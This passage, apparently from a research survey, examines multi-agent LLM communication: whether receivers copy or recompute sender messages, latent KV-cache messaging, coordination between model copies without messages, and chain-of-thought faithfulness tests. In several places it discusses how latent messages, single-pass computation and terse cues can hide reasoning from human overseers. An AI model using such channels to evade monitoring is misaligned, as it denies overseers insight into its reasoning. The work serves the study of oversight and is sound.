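Gong and colleagues treat the positive interaction as a check on their design, since a receiver that can barely answer is bound to gain more from a message. Evidence added between 27 and 49 points without a message, but with one it added less than 2 points on four of the benchmarks and 8.7 on BIRD. On HotpotQA, the receiver did best with the evidence alone, and adding the message lowered its average to almost exactly what it scored with the message alone. The receiver seems much more likely to have been following the sender than doing its own work, although similar averages can come from different answers.

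The messages sometimes helped even receivers that had good evidence. When the much stronger gpt-5.4 was the sender, its messages raised the score on MuSiQue by 29.3 points even though the receiver already had the passages. The answer was in the text, but the receiver needed help finding it. This is close to the case in the proof, where a message adds little or no new information but produces a large gain, though gpt-5.4 may also have known things the receiver did not.

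A message can help in this way even when its conclusion is wrong. On MuSiQue, Moonshot's kimi-k2.6 sent wrong answers to 87 questions, yet its messages raised the receiver's average score on those questions by 10.5 points. They added 19.1 points on the 69 questions the receiver could not answer alone, but took away 22.8 points on the 18 it could. Gong and colleagues looked at 22 questions where a wrong message had helped. In 86% of them, the right answer appeared somewhere in kimi's reasoning, and the receiver had evidently picked it out.

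### Being able to recompute and doing so

A receiver that can work out the answer may still take it from the message. Gong and colleagues counted a receiver as able to answer a question if it was right in at least two of three runs with the evidence alone. By that standard, receivers that saw a message lost 297 of the correct answers they could reach unaided, or 11.1%. The worst case was kimi-k2.6, which lost 24 of 75 (32%) when writing database queries.

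Nearly all the audited answers matched the sender's particular mistake, so these losses weren't random confusion. If each question had five plausible wrong answers, random errors would match the sender's about 20% of the time.

The 11.1% also understates how often receivers follow a wrong message, because it includes questions the sender got right. A separate test on HotpotQA used only questions that the receiver could answer and the sender had got wrong. In that test, gpt-4o-mini switched to a wrong answer on 17 of 64 questions, DeepSeek's model on 10 of 64, and kimi on 3 of 70. When a placeholder replaced the message, the counts were 1, 1 and 0. Describing the message as the output of an unverified tool made no significant difference, and neither did telling the receiver that its own evidence took precedence.

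Xie and colleagues' ideal receiver can ignore an unhelpful message, but real receivers often fail to. When the receiver had evidence, messages from gpt-4o-mini significantly lowered the average score in 13 of 20 combinations, excluding DROP, which means that what Xie and colleagues call the tax was larger than the gain.

Perhaps the receivers never tried to work out the answer because the message already gave them one. To test this, Gong and colleagues had receivers answer from the evidence and recorded their answers before showing them the message. Receivers still abandoned correct answers for the sender's wrong ones at about the same rate. They had recomputed the answer, but this didn't produce a bypass because a receiver also has to trust its own result over the message.

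Some receivers' written reasoning shows the same thing. One question was which of two film directors, Wayne Wang or W. D. Richter, is from the US. According to the evidence, Wang was born in Hong Kong and Richter in Connecticut. DeepSeek's model chose Richter when it had no message. The sender chose Wang. With that message, DeepSeek's model cited the evidence for both men, wrote that the teammate "oddly picks Wayne Wang", and then answered Wang too "for consistency". Two annotators read 60 such traces from DeepSeek's model and kimi, and judged that in nearly all of them the model cited relevant evidence before following the sender's mistake. Models don't always write down how they reach an answer, so the traces are weaker evidence than the recorded first answers.

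### Reversing the conclusion

When the message and the evidence agree, reading the message and recomputing from the evidence lead to the same answer, so accuracy can't show which one the receiver did. Reversing the message's conclusion while leaving the evidence unchanged can distinguish them. The receiver should change its answer if it took it from the message, and keep it if it relied on its own work.

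A message borrowed from another example would be less useful for this purpose. A receiver can detect that a note about the wrong film is irrelevant and go back to the evidence, even if it would have copied a relevant note without checking. The reversed message avoids this problem because it is about the right question and looks as plausible as the original.

Gong and colleagues had another language model rewrite each message so that its reasoning led to a different answer. On the HotpotQA questions where the sender was right, the receiver scored 90.8 with no message, 96.0 with the original and 57.0 with the rewritten one. The receiver could therefore do nearly all of this work itself, but on many questions it didn't rely on that ability when given a rewritten message. On many others it still followed the evidence, since its score stayed well above zero. On questions where the sender was wrong,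 the receiver scored 57.4 with no message, 37.0 with the original and 66.7 with a corrected one.

The drop was much steeper on 2WikiMultihopQA. When the sender was right, the receiver's score fell from 82.7 with the original message to 10.6 with the reversed one. The receiver scored 54.0 with no message, so the reversed message made it lose most of what it could do alone.

The rewrite changed more than the conclusion, since the original and new messages shared only 60 to 73% of their tokens. The researchers therefore tried a smaller edit that changed only the final answer and at most one sentence stating it. They used questions that the receiver had already answered correctly by itself. After the edit, gpt-4o-mini got 12 of 48 MuSiQue questions and 9 of 81 HotpotQA questions wrong, while DeepSeek's model got 13 of 51 and 10 of 80 wrong. The edit had little effect on Kimi on either dataset,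 and it caused only one error in 113 database queries across all three receivers. A receiver that writes a query from a clear description of a database may more easily notice that a draft is wrong, though the edit also left most of the sender's correct reasoning in place.

So the same receiver can depend on messages for one kind of task and disregard them for another, and a single figure for its "reliance" would hide this. The reversal test also shows only what the receiver does when the message contradicts the evidence, and in ordinary use the two often agree. A receiver that works out every answer itself and defers to the message only when they differ would change its answer if the conclusion were reversed, but so would a receiver that copies every time. Gong and colleagues accept that their data can't show whether a receiver drops its own reasoning or keeps it and gives the message too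 much weight.

Correcting a wrong conclusion in a message often corrected the receiver's answer, so people who supervise agents by editing their messages have less reason to worry that a receiver with the same material will always ignore the edits. But the results also mean that a receiver able to check a message can't be relied on to catch a mistake in it.

### A cache the receiver could have computed

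The experiments so far used text, which the sender usually writes after some reasoning. Chen and colleagues instead had the sender read the question and pass on its KV cache without generating any tokens. They used one model, Qwen3-4B, as both sender and receiver. The weights and the question fully determine this cache, so a receiver that has both could recompute it. The cache provides new information only to a receiver that hasn't seen the question.

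Qwen3-4B keeps its keys and values in 288 groups, eight in each of 36 layers. Chen and colleagues set some of these groups to zero in the transmitted cache to see how much the receiver could lose before it failed.

They first had to decide which groups to keep. They switched off random sets of attention heads in the sender, about 5% at a time, and measured the receiver's accuracy on 100 examples. After 200 trials, they fitted a regression to estimate how much each head mattered, added up the estimates within each group, and ranked the groups.

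When the receiver also had the question, it was nearly as accurate with ten groups as with all 288. Accuracy was 88.3% with ten groups and 91.7% with all 288 on GSM8K, 87.3% and 88.0% on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, and 69.9% and 69.8% on algebra problems. When the receiver did not have the question, accuracy stayed low even with 150 groups. With 250 groups, it reached 83.4% on GSM8K, compared with 88.0% with the full cache.

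Ten groups chosen at random did just as well, with 88.4% on GSM8K, so the result doesn't show that the ten selected groups are essential. A receiver that already has the question probably needs little from the cache, so it hardly matters which part it gets. The receiver without the question had to recover it from the cache, and needed most of the cache to do so.

With 50 groups and the question available, however, accuracy on GSM8K was 87.6% for the highest-ranked groups and only 60.5% for groups chosen at random. The receiver could still see the whole problem, but it did far worse with 50 random groups than with ten, so the cache was affecting its answers. A damaged message can lower a receiver's accuracy even when the receiver doesn't need the message, much as bad text messages misled receivers that could have answered alone.

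Chen and colleagues warn against comparing these scores with the receiver's accuracy when it gets no cache. Their figures for the receiver alone come from separate evaluation runs, so the difference is not a controlled estimate of what communication adds. The experiment shows how sensitive the receiver is to losing parts of the cache, with and without the question, but not how much of its score it would have reached unaided. Chen and colleagues also caution that their ranking rests on only 200 trials for 1,152 heads, and does not identify the smallest cache that would work.

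### Work that leaves no text

A more capable receiver can recompute more of a sender's reasoning, and it may do some of that work without writing it out. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026) found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining. As it grows, receivers will be able to recompute longer pieces of a sender's reasoning from a shared input, and an overseer will see no sign of this in the message or the receiver's output.

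Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed estimating how much such hidden work a model's design allows by measuring the longest chain of calculation the system can carry out without passing through readable text. For a standard model that reasons in words, this is the length of one pass through the network, however much it writes. Text messages between agents don't lengthen the chain, because each message is readable. Passing internal states between agents can lengthen it, and so can feeding a model's internal states back into it.

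The measure is only a proxy, and Redwood Research points out that it ignores training choices that also affect how readable a model's reasoning is. But it helps to separate two kinds of receiver. A receiver that must write out a long calculation to reach the sender's conclusion leaves a record of recomputing it. One that can do the calculation in a single pass may give the same answer without writing out the steps, and the log would look the same as if it had copied the message.

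## Recomputing from shared weights

A receiver that has the sender's weights but none of its inputs has no information about the current task until a message arrives. But both models have the same stored facts from training, and they tend to draw the same inferences and single out the same option from a list. The receiver can therefore sometimes reach the sender's conclusion from a message that contains very little information.

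### Stored facts and fresh ones

If the sender looks up who painted *The Night Watch*, a copy that knows the question can supply Rembrandt's name from memory. But if the sender reads that the school has changed its gate code to 4071, the copy can only guess the new code, because the school chose it after the copy's training ended.

Sharing weights gives the copy no advantage in guessing. Let Z be the code, which a machine draws from N equally likely values after training. The receiver's guess G depends on its weights, its own input and chance, and none of these carries information about Z. If G is always one of the N codes, then:

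P(G = Z) = Σ P(G = z) · P(Z = z) = (1/N) · Σ P(G = z) = 1/N

The weights don't affect the result, so a copy of the sender does no better than any other model. Cheng and colleagues made facts of this kind by pairing random seven-letter strings at test time, so the pairs were almost certainly not in the training text. The sender and receiver were both copies of Qwen3-8B, and the receiver had to choose among four options. When the sender had seen only irrelevant pairs, the receiver was right 23 to 25% of the time.

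Public documents are less safe because the receiver may remember their contents from training. In *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication Gives 94% CacheBack*, Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model read different Wikipedia articles and send messages to a fourth. One benchmark question asks for the highest elevation in each of the five largest US states. The receiver may remember that Alaska's is 20,310 feet, even though only a sender has the article. With Qwen3-8B, the receiver answered 55.3% of questions correctly from selected parts of the senders' internal states and 40.7% from text messages. This comparison doesn't measure how many answers the receiver could have recalled with no message.

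### Habits of inference

As in the bus example, a copy with the same premises as the sender tends to make the same assumptions and mistakes. But the copy still needs those premises. If it doesn't know how many people need buses, it can work out what the sender would order for 300 people or for 400, but not which order is right.

Gong and colleagues' database questions give a rough measure of how often copies succeed and fail together. Their sender, gpt-4o-mini, answered 58 of 150 correctly. A copy working alone from a description of the database also answered 58 correctly. If their successes were unrelated, both would have solved about 22 of the same questions (58 × 58 ÷ 150). The researchers' counts imply that both solved about 41. The copy solved roughly 71% of the questions the sender got right and 18% of those the sender got wrong.

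Some of the overlap arises because some questions are easy for any competent model. Most of the other models that Gong and colleagues tried solved more of the questions the sender failed than the copy did, but most of them were also better at the task. So these figures can't show how much of the overlap comes from shared weights.

### Choosing the same option without talking

People who cannot communicate can often make the same choice. Two strangers who will win a prize if they name the same number between 1 and 100 often choose 1, 50 or 100. Game theorists call such choices focal points, because they stand out to both players even though the rules don't favour them.

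In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on 28 questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. A typical question lists five options, such as Friday lunchtime, Monday morning and Saturday night. Under the instruction "pick", a player just chooses one. Under "guess", the player tries to name a partner's choice, and under "coordinate", both players score only if their choices match. The players never exchange messages.

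Suppose n players answer a question with k options, and n_j of them choose option j. The chance that two players drawn at random made the same choice is

CI = Σ n_j (n_j − 1) / (n (n − 1)).

Aharon and colleagues multiply this by k. The result averages 1 if everyone chooses at random and reaches k if everyone agrees. The table gives the averages for people and for two families of models when none of them were given advice on how to choose.

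| Questions and instruction | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People agreed much more when they were trying to, but the models agreed nearly as much when they were only picking for themselves. Most of the models' agreement therefore seems to come from common tendencies rather than from thinking about a partner. Giving OpenAI's gpt-oss models more reasoning didn't help either. The larger one often wrote a long rationale and then chose the first option on the list.

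Aharon and colleagues also found that a pool of models from one family agreed more than a mixed pool of Llama, Qwen and gpt-oss models. When the instruction was to coordinate, mixing gpt-oss-120B's answers with people's answers gave a lower index than people alone, by 0.54 on the Amsterdam questions and 0.87 on the Nottingham ones. Different answers stood out to people and to models. Asked to choose among 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people favoured 2000, while many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime. Asked to choose among several prizes, people chose money, and models trying to coordinate mostly chose chocolate.

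A family isn't quite a set of copies, since the Llama pool contained three related models with different weights. But a little algebra shows why copies should agree more. Two copies that answer independently choose option j with probability p_j each, so they match with probability Σ p_j². If another model's probabilities are q_j, it matches one of the copies with probability Σ p_j q_j. Then:

½ (Σ p_j² + Σ q_j²) − Σ p_j q_j = ½ Σ (p_j − q_j)² ≥ 0

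So two models match their own copies, on average, at least as often as they match each other. If one model chooses heads 80% of the time and another chooses tails 80% of the time, each matches its own copy 68% of the time and the other model 32% of the time. But a single model can match another model more often than it matches its own copy. A model that chooses heads 60% of the time matches its copy 52% of the time, but 60% of the time it matches a model that always chooses heads.

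On a question with five options, the Llama models' best average of 2.50 would mean that two answers match half the time. A message naming the choice would let them match every time, so shared salience replaces a good part of such a message, but far from all of it. It also depends on a shared input, because the players have to see the options. On one question, the models almost always chose the first option listed. Copies with that habit agree if they see the list in the same order, but may disagree if the software shuffles it separately for each copy.

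The study's other tasks provide less evidence about copies. In the Bargaining Table, two players separately assign discs on a board to one player or the other, and both lose points for any disc they assign differently. The researchers paired models with recorded human choices. With gpt-oss-120B as the first player, the pair earned a combined 60.8 points, compared with 51.5 for two people. The last task, predicting where rescuers found missing hikers, had no second player.

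Agreeing on an option is also different from finding out a fact. If the sender has read that the trip leaves on Wednesday evening, a receiver that guesses Saturday night because it stands out is wrong. But shared salience can spoil a test if the sender makes up the secret, because a copy asked to invent a random code may well invent the same one. The tester should instead draw the code with a random number generator.

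### A message the receiver makes for itself

Zhang and Emu tested directly whether a receiver could replace the sender's message with its own. They used LatentMAS with the same model, either Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, as both sender and receiver. The sender (one or more agents before the final one) ran 40 steps of reasoning in internal states and passed its KV cache to the receiver. The receiver then wrote out its reasoning and answer in up to 2,048 tokens.

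The receiver attempted each problem with no message, with the sender's message, with messages from four other problems, and with a message it generated itself. To generate its own message, the receiver ran the same kind of internal steps on the problem as the sender, with the same amount of computation, and then used the result as if it had come from a sender. Its weights, prompt and answering procedure were the same in every case.

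The earlier identity separated the content gain, A_right − A_other, from the effect of having any message. Let A_self be the receiver's accuracy with a self-generated message. Adding and subtracting it splits the content gain in two:

A_right − A_other = (A_self − A_other) + (A_right − A_self)

The first bracket is what the receiver's own message adds over a message about another problem. The second is what a message from a separate sender adds beyond that. The table gives both in percentage points, with the receiver's part calculated by subtraction.

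| Test | Content gain | Receiver's own message | Separate sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 4B | +5.17 | +7.17 | −2.00 |
| MATH-500, 4B | +6.67 | 0.00 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, 8B | +1.88 | −8.12 | +10.00 |

On GSM8K, the receiver did slightly better with its own message than with the sender's, which suggests that it could have supplied the useful content itself. The confidence interval for the difference of −2.00 includes zero, so this isn't evidence that a separate sender does harm. A replacement test would have suggested that the sender was contributing something, because the right message clearly beat a message about another problem.

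The 8B result on MATH-500 is the reverse. Replacing the sender's message with one about another problem lowered the score by only 1.88 points, but replacing it with the receiver's own message lowered it by 10 points, with a 95% interval of 2.5 to 20. Removing the message also lowered the score by 10 points, so the receiver gained nothing from its own message, yet it gained 8.13 points from a message about an unrelated problem. It is strange that a message about the wrong problem helped more than the receiver's own message about the right one, and with 40 problems this may be chance.

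If the 10 points are real, they must come from the sender's role instructions and whatever earlier agents passed to it. Both agents had the same weights and the same question, so the sender had no other knowledge that the receiver lacked. Luck in writing the message can't explain the points either, because Cheng and colleagues describe the sender's part of LatentMAS as deterministic. A copy with the same instructions and inputs would therefore produce the same cache. An engineer might get the same benefit from one agent by giving it the sender's instructions.

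A message the receiver generates itself can't replace one from a sender that has private facts. Gazzaev and colleagues gave two agents with the same base model different parts of a chain of facts to look up. The receiver answered 8.6% of questions correctly with no message and 72.9% with the correct message, but its accuracy stayed close to chance with a self-generated message.

### What 40 problems can show

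The MATH-500 results come from a single run on 60 problems for the 4B model and 40 for the 8B model, so the 8B model's advantage from a separate sender is a net four problems, with an interval of one to eight. GSM8K had 100 problems and three runs for the 4B model, but repeated runs on the same problems provide less information than new problems would. Zhang and Emu also tested ARC-Challenge, where the content gains were 2.34 points for the 4B model and 1.56 for the 8B model, and both intervals included zero.

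An interval that includes zero doesn't show that an effect is zero, or even small. Zhang and Emu called an effect negligible only if its whole interval lay within one point of zero. None of the intervals they plotted for GSM8K and MATH-500 met this standard, so they could not show that a separate sender, or the right content, made no practical difference.

The standard is hard to meet, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose changing the message changes whether the answer is right on 10% of problems, with equal numbers of gains and losses. The 95% interval for the change in accuracy extends about 1.96 × √(0.1/n) on either side of zero, where n is the number of problems. That is 6.2 percentage points with 100 problems, and shrinking it to one point takes about 3,800.

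Cheng and colleagues used larger samples and a looser standard. They ran 500 problems in each condition five times and tested whether the content gain was within 2.8 points of zero, a margin they took from the improvement over text messages that LatentMAS's developers had reported. The gain fell within that margin on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge at three sizes of Qwen3, and on medical questions with the 8B model. This is hard to reconcile with the 5.17 points that Zhang and Emu found on GSM8K. Cheng and colleagues used problems from GSM8K's training set, which the models may have memorised, and memorisation would make messages less useful. Zhang and Emu's estimate may also be too high. In either case, Cheng and colleagues' bound applies to the content gain and doesn't establish how much a separate sender adds over a self-generated message.

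### One result, two explanations

When two copies of a model work on the same question and the message between them adds little, there are at least two possible reasons. The question may contain all that any competent model needs, so a receiver with quite different weights would also have managed without the message. Or the answer may depend on something that only copies tend to share, such as an arbitrary assumption or an unusual way of starting the problem. Either reason could produce the single number that the experiment gives.

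The GSM8K result has this problem because Zhang and Emu had no receiver with different weights. The shared question was probably enough for the receiver to work out the answer, since school arithmetic is easy for many models, but their experiment can't confirm it. Withholding the question from the copy would show whether shared weights are enough without shared inputs. Cheng and colleagues already showed, using random strings, that shared weights are not enough for fresh facts. But that leaves open what shared weights add when the receiver has the question.

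An engineer who wants a receiver to depend on its messages needs to know whether shared inputs or shared weights cause the bypass. If shared inputs cause it, the engineer has to withhold them, and switching to another company's model won't help. If shared weights cause much of it, a different model might help even when it sees the same inputs.

### Crossing weights with inputs

Separating the two sources takes a two-by-two design, in which the agents have the same or different weights and the same or different inputs. Comparing one pair of copies with one mixed pair isn't enough, because the mixed pair may contain a better sender or a weaker receiver. A tester can control for this by using two models, A and B, and having each send messages both to its own copy and to the other model. In this invented example, each entry is the number of points a message adds over no message.

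| Sender and receiver | Both see the problem | Only the sender sees it |
|---|---|---|
| A to A | +2 | +80 |
| B to B | +1 | +74 |
| A to B | +6 | +78 |
| B to A | +5 | +75 |

When both agents see the problem, messages add an average of 1.5 points between copies and 5.5 between different models. Each average includes A and B once as sender and once as receiver, so a model that is generally better in either role raises both averages equally. The 4-point gap suggests that messages between copies contain less that is new to the receiver. When only the sender sees the problem, the averages are 77 for copies and 76.5 for different models, so sharing weights makes almost no difference.

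Sharing weights could also make messages more valuable. A copy of the sender may understand a terse hint that another model can't, because it fills in the missing reasoning as the sender would have. This could offset the loss from redundancy and leave the averages equal even though the weights matter. Adding messages the receiver generates itself would help separate the two effects by showing how much it can produce without a hint.

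Researchers have run experiments in all four combinations, but these generally don't isolate the effect of the weights. *LatComm* (2026) describes a system that compresses a text into a short message, which the receiver reads in place of the text. The paper reports scores for several pairs of models and for a constant message that is the same for every example. With Qwen3.5-0.8B as the receiver, messages from its own copy scored 4.7 points above the constant message, and messages from two larger Qwen models scored 5.2 and 5.5 points above it. When the small Qwen model sent messages to a Gemma model instead, the advantage was 5.2 points. These results show little sign that sharing weights mattered when the receiver lacked the text, but the system had to be trained, which may have removed differences between the pairs.

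The table places the main experiments by what the two agents shared.

| | Both see the question and evidence | Only the sender sees some of the material |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights | Zhang and Emu; Cheng and colleagues, standard benchmarks | Cheng and colleagues, random strings; Gazzaev and colleagues; Rossi and colleagues |
| Different weights | Li and colleagues; Gong and colleagues, four receivers; Chen and colleagues, mixed pairs | Gong and colleagues, evidence withheld; Chen and colleagues, mixed pairs; *LatComm* |

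Chen and colleagues tested pairs of different models, with and without showing the receiver the question, which required training a component to translate the sender's cache for the receiver. That training included 2,000 steps on GSM8K, algebra and ARC-Challenge problems. With an 8B Qwen3 sender and a 4B receiver that couldn't see the question, accuracy on GSM8K was 91.4%. Their test with two copies of the 4B model used a smaller sender and no such training, so comparing the two experiments can't isolate the effect of shared weights.

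Gong and colleagues came closest to running the full design. They sent gpt-4o-mini's messages to a copy of itself and to models from four other companies, both with and without the evidence. On HotpotQA without the evidence, a message added 34.3 points for the copy but only 13.6 for Zhipu's glm-5. If shared knowledge were all that mattered, the copy should have gained less, because it had already learned whatever the sender had. glm-5 probably gained less because it is a stronger model that already knew more of the answers. Separating the effect of ability from that of shared weights would require receivers of similar ability and messages sent in both directions.

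## Why both high and low dependence can mislead

The gains that Gong and colleagues measured show how much each receiver needed the message, but not how much of the sender's reasoning the message contained. A person who reads messages to oversee agents needs to know both.

The removal test doesn't show whether a message contained reasoning. A message may contain reasoning even if removing it leaves the answer unchanged, and it may contain none even if removing it spoils the answer.

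### When removing the message changes nothing

Laid out in steps, the argument from low dependence is:

1. The receiver gives the same answer with and without the message.
2. If the message contained the reasoning behind that answer, removing it would change the answer.
3. Therefore the message doesn't contain the reasoning.

The bus example is a counterexample because the message contained all the working, yet the receiver ordered eight buses even without the message. Step 2 is wrong because the receiver can have another way to reach the answer.

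The receiver may have used the message even if its output would have been the same without it. Philosophers have argued about a similar problem for decades. On a simple theory of causation, one event causes another if the second wouldn't have happened without the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes a well-known difficulty with this theory. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle was. Suzy's throw broke the bottle, even though it would have broken without her throw because Billy's was a backup cause. If both rocks had hit at once, each hard enough to break the bottle, the breakage would have been overdetermined, meaning it had more than one sufficient cause.

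A receiver that can see the bus problem may read "eight" in the message and do the sum only if the message is missing. Or it may read the figure and do the sum as well. In both cases, the order stays at eight if the tester deletes only the message or only the problem. The order changes only when the tester deletes both, and even then the tester can't tell which one the receiver had been using.

David Lewis, who developed the best-known theory of this kind, later proposed considering small changes to a cause as well as its absence. If Suzy throws a lighter rock, the bottle breaks differently, but a lighter rock from Billy makes no difference. Testers apply the same idea to agents when they reverse a message's conclusion. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone has to decide which changes are small enough to count, since Billy's throw would have mattered if he had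 thrown much earlier. Testers likewise have to decide how much to change a message. A receiver that would copy "nine" may reject "400 buses" as absurd and work from the problem instead, so a tester who tried only 400 would wrongly conclude that the message had no influence.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) likewise recommends a richer set of interventions when redundant causes leave several explanations open. It warns that researchers don't know in advance which interventions will separate redundant routes that operate only in some contexts.

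### Backups inside a language model

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found the same pattern among the parts of a single network. They studied a model with 7 billion weights as it completed factual statements, such as which sport a named player plays. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, and the model predicts the next token from the final total, so the researchers could measure how far each layer pushed the total towards the model's answer.

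McGrath and colleagues then replaced one attention layer's output with the output it gave on a different prompt. The model's support for the answer usually fell by less than that layer had contributed, because a later attention layer contributed more and some other layers, which normally push against the answer, did so less. For layers in the middle of the network, these responses offset about 70% of the loss. They therefore caution against treating a part as unimportant because removing it has little effect.

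Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found this compensation in several families of models, on ordinary text and for single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token, and replacing the head lowers that score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. The repair was partial and very uneven, and on some tokens the model did better without the head. Possibly 30% of the repair came from rescaling rather than backup. The model rescales its running total before predicting a token, so removing one part can make the others count for more.

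*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, layers partly cancel what the previous layer wrote, even in an intact model. The amount they cancel depends on how much the previous layer wrote. Removing a layer would therefore also remove some of the cancellation, so the net loss would be small even if the model had no second route to the answer. Messages between agents can also look unimportant because opposite effects cancel, as two nearly did in the 4B model's GSM8K results.

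The parallel is limited because a network's layers learned to work together during training, and why they compensate for one another is still unclear. The explanation is clear for a receiver that can see the question, since it has a backup whenever it can answer without the message.

### When removing the message changes the answer

The argument from high dependence is:

1. The receiver answers correctly with the message and wrongly without it.
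2. Reaching the answer takes reasoning, which the receiver didn't manage without the message.
3. Therefore the message contains the reasoning.

Steps 1 and 2 can both be true when step 3 is false. One possibility is that any message would have helped. For example, Cheng and colleagues found that on medical questions, blanking the message did far more damage than swapping it. A replacement test can detect this. Another possibility is that the message is a cue, which is specific to the example but contains little of the reasoning, and the receiver reconstructs the rest from what it shares with the sender. A replacement test can't detect that. Three examples show how hard it can be to say what a cue contains.

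Suppose both agents have the same 600-page repair manual, and the sender's whole message is "page 214". The receiver turns to that page and follows the procedure correctly. It picks the wrong procedure if it gets no message or gets the page number from another example. Selecting one page out of 600 takes about 9 bits (log₂ 600 ≈ 9.2), while the procedure may be hundreds of words long. A person who reads the message can learn the procedure only by looking it up in the manual. An overseer can get a copy of the manual, but if the message points to a habit that both agents acquired in training, looking it up is much harder.

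Suppose the receiver has to show that 1,000,003 is not the sum of two square numbers, and the sender writes "look at remainders after dividing by 4". Even squares leave a remainder of 0 and odd squares leave 1, so the sum of two squares leaves 0, 1 or 2, but 1,000,003 leaves 3. The receiver may have known all this and not thought to use it. The hint includes none of the proof's steps, but it does identify the method, and choosing the method was arguably the hard part. A mathematician could complete the proof from the hint but many other readers could not, so how much it reveals depends on what the reader knows as well as on which documents they have.

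The third example is a final answer with no working, such as "89" for the smaller prime factor of 8,633. One receiver might divide, get 97, and write out a justification that the message didn't contain, in which case the number would be a cue. Another might just copy the number, as receivers often did with wrong conclusions. That receiver reconstructs nothing, and the message contains everything it used, so a human reader would know exactly what it was acting on, though not how the sender got the number. The removal test gives high dependence for both receivers.

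### Measuring what an outsider can recover

A cue is easier to recognise when someone without the shared material tries to use it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) develops a related measure for a single model's written reasoning. It separates legibility, whether a person can follow the text, from coverage, whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. A language model grades each from 0 to 4. Text in an unfamiliar code could get a low grade for legibility and full marks for coverage.

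Their imagined reader is the user who set the task, so this reader already has the question. To measure a cue, a tester would have to take the shared material away. The tester could split the sender's full working into steps and ask a reader to reconstruct them, once with the message and once without it. If R₁ and R₀ are the shares of steps that the reader recovers in the two cases, then

completeness = (R₁ − R₀) / (1 − R₀).

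Subtracting R₀ corrects for steps the reader could guess. Suppose the working has ten steps and the reader guesses two of them without a message. With a full explanation the reader recovers nine, so completeness is (0.9 − 0.2)/0.8, or about 0.88. With a one-line hint the reader recovers four, so completeness is 0.25. If another reader of similar ability who has the shared documents recovers nine steps from the same hint, then most of what the hint conveys depends on those documents.

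Shared weights are harder to remove than shared inputs, because any competent reader, whether a person or an unrelated model, shares some of the agents' knowledge. Emmons and colleagues set the reader's expertise to match the user's, and a tester could match it to that of the people who will oversee the agents. The score also describes the message and not the receiver, which may have reached the answer by different steps, so it can't replace a test with a self-generated message.

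### The same problem in a chain of thought

A chain of thought is much like a message from a model to itself. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut such reasoning short after each sentence and asked a model with 175 billion weights for its answer. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. On one of those three, ARC-Challenge, the model scored 88% without any written reasoning and 90% with it, so it clearly had another route to the answer, though the written reasoning may still have been sound and complete.

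Lanham and colleagues did not treat dependence as proof of honesty. They noted that post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes after its answer is fixed, can still be faithful, and that other reasoning can be unfaithful.

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) deleted one sentence of reasoning at a time from 16 models' answers. On GSM8K, Kimi-K2.5 was right 2% of the time when it had to answer directly and 96% with written reasoning, but deleting a sentence changed its answer in only 1.4% of cases. Single deletions may understate how much the model relies on its reasoning, because the remaining sentences may contain the same information or the model may redo the missing step from the question.

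Basu and Chakraborty try to rule out this objection for the lowest scores. They argue that if a model has k independent routes, each sufficient, deleting one sentence can change the answer at most 1/k of the time. When GPT-5.4 judged whether film reviews were positive, deletions changed 0.1% of its answers, so they conclude that redundancy would require at least 1,000 routes, which is implausible. But their inequality gives a maximum of 1,000 routes, not a minimum. Two complete routes could keep the answer the same after every deletion, so the low figure doesn't rule out redundancy.

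A sentence of Kimi's reasoning may also act as a cue. On GSM8K, a single sentence was enough to recover the answer 91% of the time. Perhaps it prompted the model to rebuild the rest, but some of these sentences may have contained the answer.

Looking only at correct answers can mislead testers. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) notes that an answer may match the written reasoning because the model took a shortcut that happened to agree with it, so it checks whether the match survives an edit to the reasoning. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes having a shortcut from relying on the text, and analyses how discarding wrong answers can distort the relation between them. Suppose a model has a shortcut on half of all questions, relies on its written reasoning on an independent half, and is right whenever either is true. It is then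 right on 75% of questions, and it relies on the text in two thirds of those, compared with half of all questions.

### Three tests that a cue can pass

Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, use three interventions to tell different problems apart. They remove the reasoning, reword it, or replace it with reasoning about an unrelated task, and see how the probability of the model's original answer changes. For removal, their score is

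(log p_with − log p_without) / −(log p_with + log p_without).

A high dependence score doesn't always mean that the model needs the text. A fall in the answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.1 scores 0.91, but a fall from 0.99 to 0.95 still scores 0.67, even though the answer would rarely change.

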